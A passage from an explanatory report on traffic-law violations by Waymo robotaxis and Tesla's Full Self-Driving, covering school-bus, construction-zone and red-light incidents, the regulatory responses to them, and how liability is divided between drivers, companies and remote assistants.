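Two more cases followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the NTSB investigation covers both. In the 12 January case, the car acted on a remote assistant's wrong answer, a human error that the November update was not designed to correct. The 14 January case involved a bus on a special-needs route.

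On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. In its notice, NHTSA states that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo reported the fix complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The query was still open at the start of December.

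The agency's finding is awkward for Waymo, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the agency had nearly a year afterward to collect more cases. If the cars had committed ten violations a month before the fix and four a month over the next eight months of school, 32 of the 52 violations would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 60%. Four a month would still be a poor result for a fix meant to end the violations. Waymo's claim about citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of the period it covers, and unrecorded violations don't lead to citations.

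### Construction zones and the freeway order

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that during a ride in May, his car sped up while he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

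Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, which is a perception error. It says the Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard, or both.

The two causes call for different remedies. Better detection would help a car that misses the cones, but not one that detects them and chooses to drive between them to avoid, say, a lorry drifting into its lane. That choice might be defensible if the car had no other way out. Waymo calls the priority inappropriate, which suggests that its own engineers didn't think the choice was justified. The filing doesn't identify the hazards, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

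Waymo installed the updated software in the second half of June. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be cleared from the road. Several officers had to block the Waymo with their vehicles before it stayed back, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

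On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any freeway in the state. KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that recurring entries into construction zones posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo responded that the events on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, so freeway rides are now halted in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as San Francisco and Los Angeles.

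Neither the DMV nor Waymo has given an end date for the suspension. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Until then, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Waymo's taxis still run on ordinary streets.

Waymo has not published a cause for either November event. Police order a traffic break by the way they drive, without a raised hand or a sign, so the car on Interstate 280 may have detected every vehicle correctly but treated the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake.

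### Red lights and wrong lanes under Tesla's system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law even while the software steers. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations that occurred with FSD engaged, covering an estimated 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

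Most of the reports describe cars running red lights or moving into opposing lanes. Six of the red-light cases ended in a crash with other vehicles, and at least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely before driving on. Several of these incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. Tesla has since taken action on that junction. Cars entered opposing lanes by, for instance, crossing a double yellow line or turning into a road past wrong-way signs.

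Some drivers complained that the car failed to detect the signal or displayed the wrong colour for it, which would be a perception error. A car that stops at a red light and then drives through it could have misread the light after stopping, responded to a signal meant for another lane, or planned badly. The published reports don't show which explanation is correct, and none of them shows that the software decided to run a light it had identified as red.

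The agency wants to know whether the software acts too suddenly for the driver to supervise it. Whether she can intervene in time depends on the manoeuvre. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car pulls away from a red light at 2 m/s², it will have moved a little over two metres by the time she brakes. If it crosses into the opposing lane at 50 km/h, it will cover 21 metres in the same time, and an oncoming car at the same speed will cover another 21. It is reasonable to hold her responsible in the first case, but in the second she may have had no chance to prevent the violation.

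Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026). In a December 2025 letter, the agency counted 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to Asianet Newsable. Ott compares the 62 complaints with the 58 incidents counted in October, but the October figure included every kind of report. Complaints alone rose from 44 to 62.

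Tesla originally had until 19 January 2026 to answer the agency's questions. The agency extended the deadline to 23 February, and later to 13 April for some of the data because of its volume (NHTSA (2026)). According to the public record, the investigation is still a preliminary evaluation. The upgrade the agency announced in March concerned a different investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility (Electrek).

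In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deadly crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly in use. Redactions in federal records of such crashes limit what the public can learn. A system could have been on without breaking a rule or causing the crash.

### Assertive by design

Deliberate rule-breaking is easier to find in design decisions than in incident reports. Gerdes and Thornton recorded that Google once let its cars exceed the speed limit where it judged this safer. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports in *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* that Tesla has promised its cars will not exceed the limit by more than 10%, and links the promise to the company's hopes of European approval. That cap would allow 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. A car that used this margin would be breaking the law by design,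 though the cap doesn't prove that any will.

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, speed through active school zones. The petition's only evidence is three video links, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant it (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). If the allegation is true, the cars' logs could show whether a car driving at 25 mph had recorded the school-zone limit of 20 and exceeded it anyway, or had missed the sign and recorded a limit of 35.

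Wilkins (2025) writes in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that Waymo has begun reprogramming its cars to drive more aggressively, but gives no technical detail. The school-bus filing is firmer evidence because Waymo itself describes in it an assertive feature meant to avoid impeding priority vehicles, and explains how that feature went wrong.

| Case | Explanation on record | Type |
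|---|---|---|
| School buses, September–November 2025 | The software wrongly concluded that the car was blocking a priority vehicle | Planning error |
| Austin school bus, 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Human error, which the software accepted |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | The cars did not recognise closure signs | Perception error |
| Bay Area freeway lanes, May 2026 | The cars put other hazards first, missed the construction zone, or both | Planning error, perception error or both |
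| Route 101 and Interstate 280, November 2026 | None published | Unknown |
| Tesla red lights and opposing lanes | Some drivers reported a wrong or missing signal display | Perception error in some cases, otherwise unknown |

In none of these cases has the company argued that its car broke a rule because obeying it would have been worse.

### What the counts leave out

A fleet that doubles its mileage will usually commit more violations even if its driving improves. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

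Waymo received the 12 school-bus citations over about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles took the cars nowhere near a stopped school bus, so a useful rate would divide the violations by the number of stopped buses the cars met. Waymo has not published that number.

There is also no comparable figure for human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing doesn't include the results. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus in Austin on 12 January, but one incident isn't enough to calculate a rate.

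The best available comparison is of crashes. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. KIOS notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company has more recently claimed reductions of 95% in serious crashes and 82% in crashes causing injury.

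These figures are evidence that Waymo's cars are safer overall, but they don't measure how often the cars break the law. Most illegal passes of a school bus end without a crash, so a company can have an excellent crash record even if its cars often pass school buses illegally. The Austin and Atlanta schools had counted 26 passes by early December 2025, and the lack of collisions is weak reassurance with so few. Even if one pass in 20 ended in a collision, the chance of seeing none in 26 would be more than one in four.

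Tesla's comparisons are more doubtful. In a letter to NHTSA that cites a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) calls the analysis behind the company's safety claims for Full Self-Driving (FSD) weak and misleading.

### Who answers for a violation

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn near a drunk-driving checkpoint. They stopped the car but could not write a ticket, because nobody was at the wheel and their citations were made out to drivers. They reported the problem to the company instead. Waymo has not publicly explained the turn in detail, so it is unclear whether the car missed a sign, misjudged the manoeuvre or was avoiding the checkpoint traffic.

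Since 1 July 2026, California officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance. The notice puts the violation on record, but the DMV can impose a stronger sanction. Rules it adopted in April 2026 allow it to restrict where and how a fleet operates. A fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a company that provides half a million rides a week, whereas losing freeway access makes its airport trips much slower. Koopman told The New York Times that the order was firmer than regulators' previous actions.

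Notices work only if officers issue them, and it is doubtful that Waymo had received one for the events on Interstate 280, because the Highway Patrol said afterward that it had had no communication with the company about them.

Federal regulators oversee the vehicle as a product and don't handle individual traffic offences. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after 22 reports of possible violations and other unexpected behaviour by its cars, and closed it after the company updated its software. In the school-bus query, regulators are in effect examining whether accepting a company's software update is enough.

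Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is engaged, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The authorities can fine the company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The scheme is not yet fully in force.

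An American driver supervising FSD has no such immunity. If FSD runs a red light, she may get the ticket, although a court could find Tesla partly to blame for a crash.

Waymo's 12 citations gave nobody a claim for damages, because civil liability depends on harm and the cars injured no one. When someone is hurt, an American court may treat the violation as evidence of negligence, or as negligence in itself, if the law exists to prevent that kind of accident. A car that passes a school bus's stop arm and hits a child clearly meets that condition, but the violation is irrelevant if the car passes safely and another driver runs into it a kilometre later.

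Obeying the law isn't a complete defence, since reasonable care sometimes requires more than the traffic code does. An injured person may also claim that the software was defective, typically by showing that a safer design was feasible. American courts generally don't allow a later repair, such as Waymo's November update, as proof of an earlier defect, even if it seems to show that a safer design was feasible. This is partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs.

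### A crash after the car refused

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway when a ladder falls from the van ahead. The person in the driver's seat steers left. The software predicts that she will hit a motorcycle and suppresses her steering for a second, as UN Regulation 157 permits. The car hits the ladder, and a passenger is injured.

The car prevented the driver from carrying out her choice, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the result. The company has to justify the car's refusal. If the motorcycle was there, the refusal may have led to a lesser injury instead of a death, and the company has a good defence. If the motorcycle was a false detection, the car blocked a sensible manoeuvre because of a perception error. The car would log "imminent collision" as the reason in both cases, so investigators need the sensor data to tell them apart.

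A court should judge the refusal on the information reasonably available to the car at the time. Otherwise, liability could discourage a useful safety feature. For example, a fleet's software might prevent 300 crashes a year by blocking bad steering but cause ten by blocking good steering. The people hurt in those ten crashes could point to a record of the car resisting the wheel, while the people spared by the software would have no reason to contact anyone. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits could remove the feature, since the UN rules don't require it. There would then be 290 more crashes a year, many of them legally the drivers' fault.

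An injured passenger needs compensation even if the car's refusal to follow the human's steering was reasonable. British law partly separates compensation from fault. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must normally compensate the victim first and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault. The dispute about the steering is then between companies with access to the data. But a lawyer could still argue about who was driving in the second when the human was turning the wheel and the car was holding it back.

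### A crash after the car obeyed

In Texas, by contrast, a human overrode the software before a fatal crash, in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system.

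The driver is the obvious person to hold responsible for the crash, because the car followed the driver's pedal input. Tesla could add that pressing the accelerator is a normal way to take control, and that a car that ignored it would be dangerous in other circumstances. A claimant could reply that no driver means to accelerate into a house, and that other manufacturers already sell systems that limit power when a driver accelerates toward an obstacle. The claim would depend on whether the car's sensors could have detected the danger in time at that speed. It would also depend on whether the driver meant to brake, because a system designed for pedal errors may not stop somebody who is accelerating on purpose.

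With a remote assistant, the division of blame matters less to the victim. If the Waymo in Austin had hit a child after the assistant wrongly answered "No", the company could hardly have avoided responsibility by blaming the assistant, since it chose to let her answer decide what the car did. Her share of the fault would matter mainly between Waymo and any contractor that employed her. German law requires a driverless vehicle to refuse a technical supervisor's dangerous manoeuvre, so a vehicle that carried one out would also have failed to meet that requirement.

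A passenger who asks a driverless taxi for an illegal U-turn bears some moral responsibility if the taxi makes the turn and hits a cyclist. But most of the liability should fall on the company, because it decided which requests its cars would accept and the passenger can't see what the sensors detect. A passenger should bear a large share of the liability only if she deceived the car, for instance by inventing a medical emergency.

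A police officer's order is different because it can make the manoeuvre lawful. If an officer waves a car through a red light and it hits a cyclist, the company can cite the order as a defence to the charge of running the light. Its only defence to the claim that the car should have seen the cyclist is that the cyclist was hidden from the car's sensors or appeared too late for it to stop.
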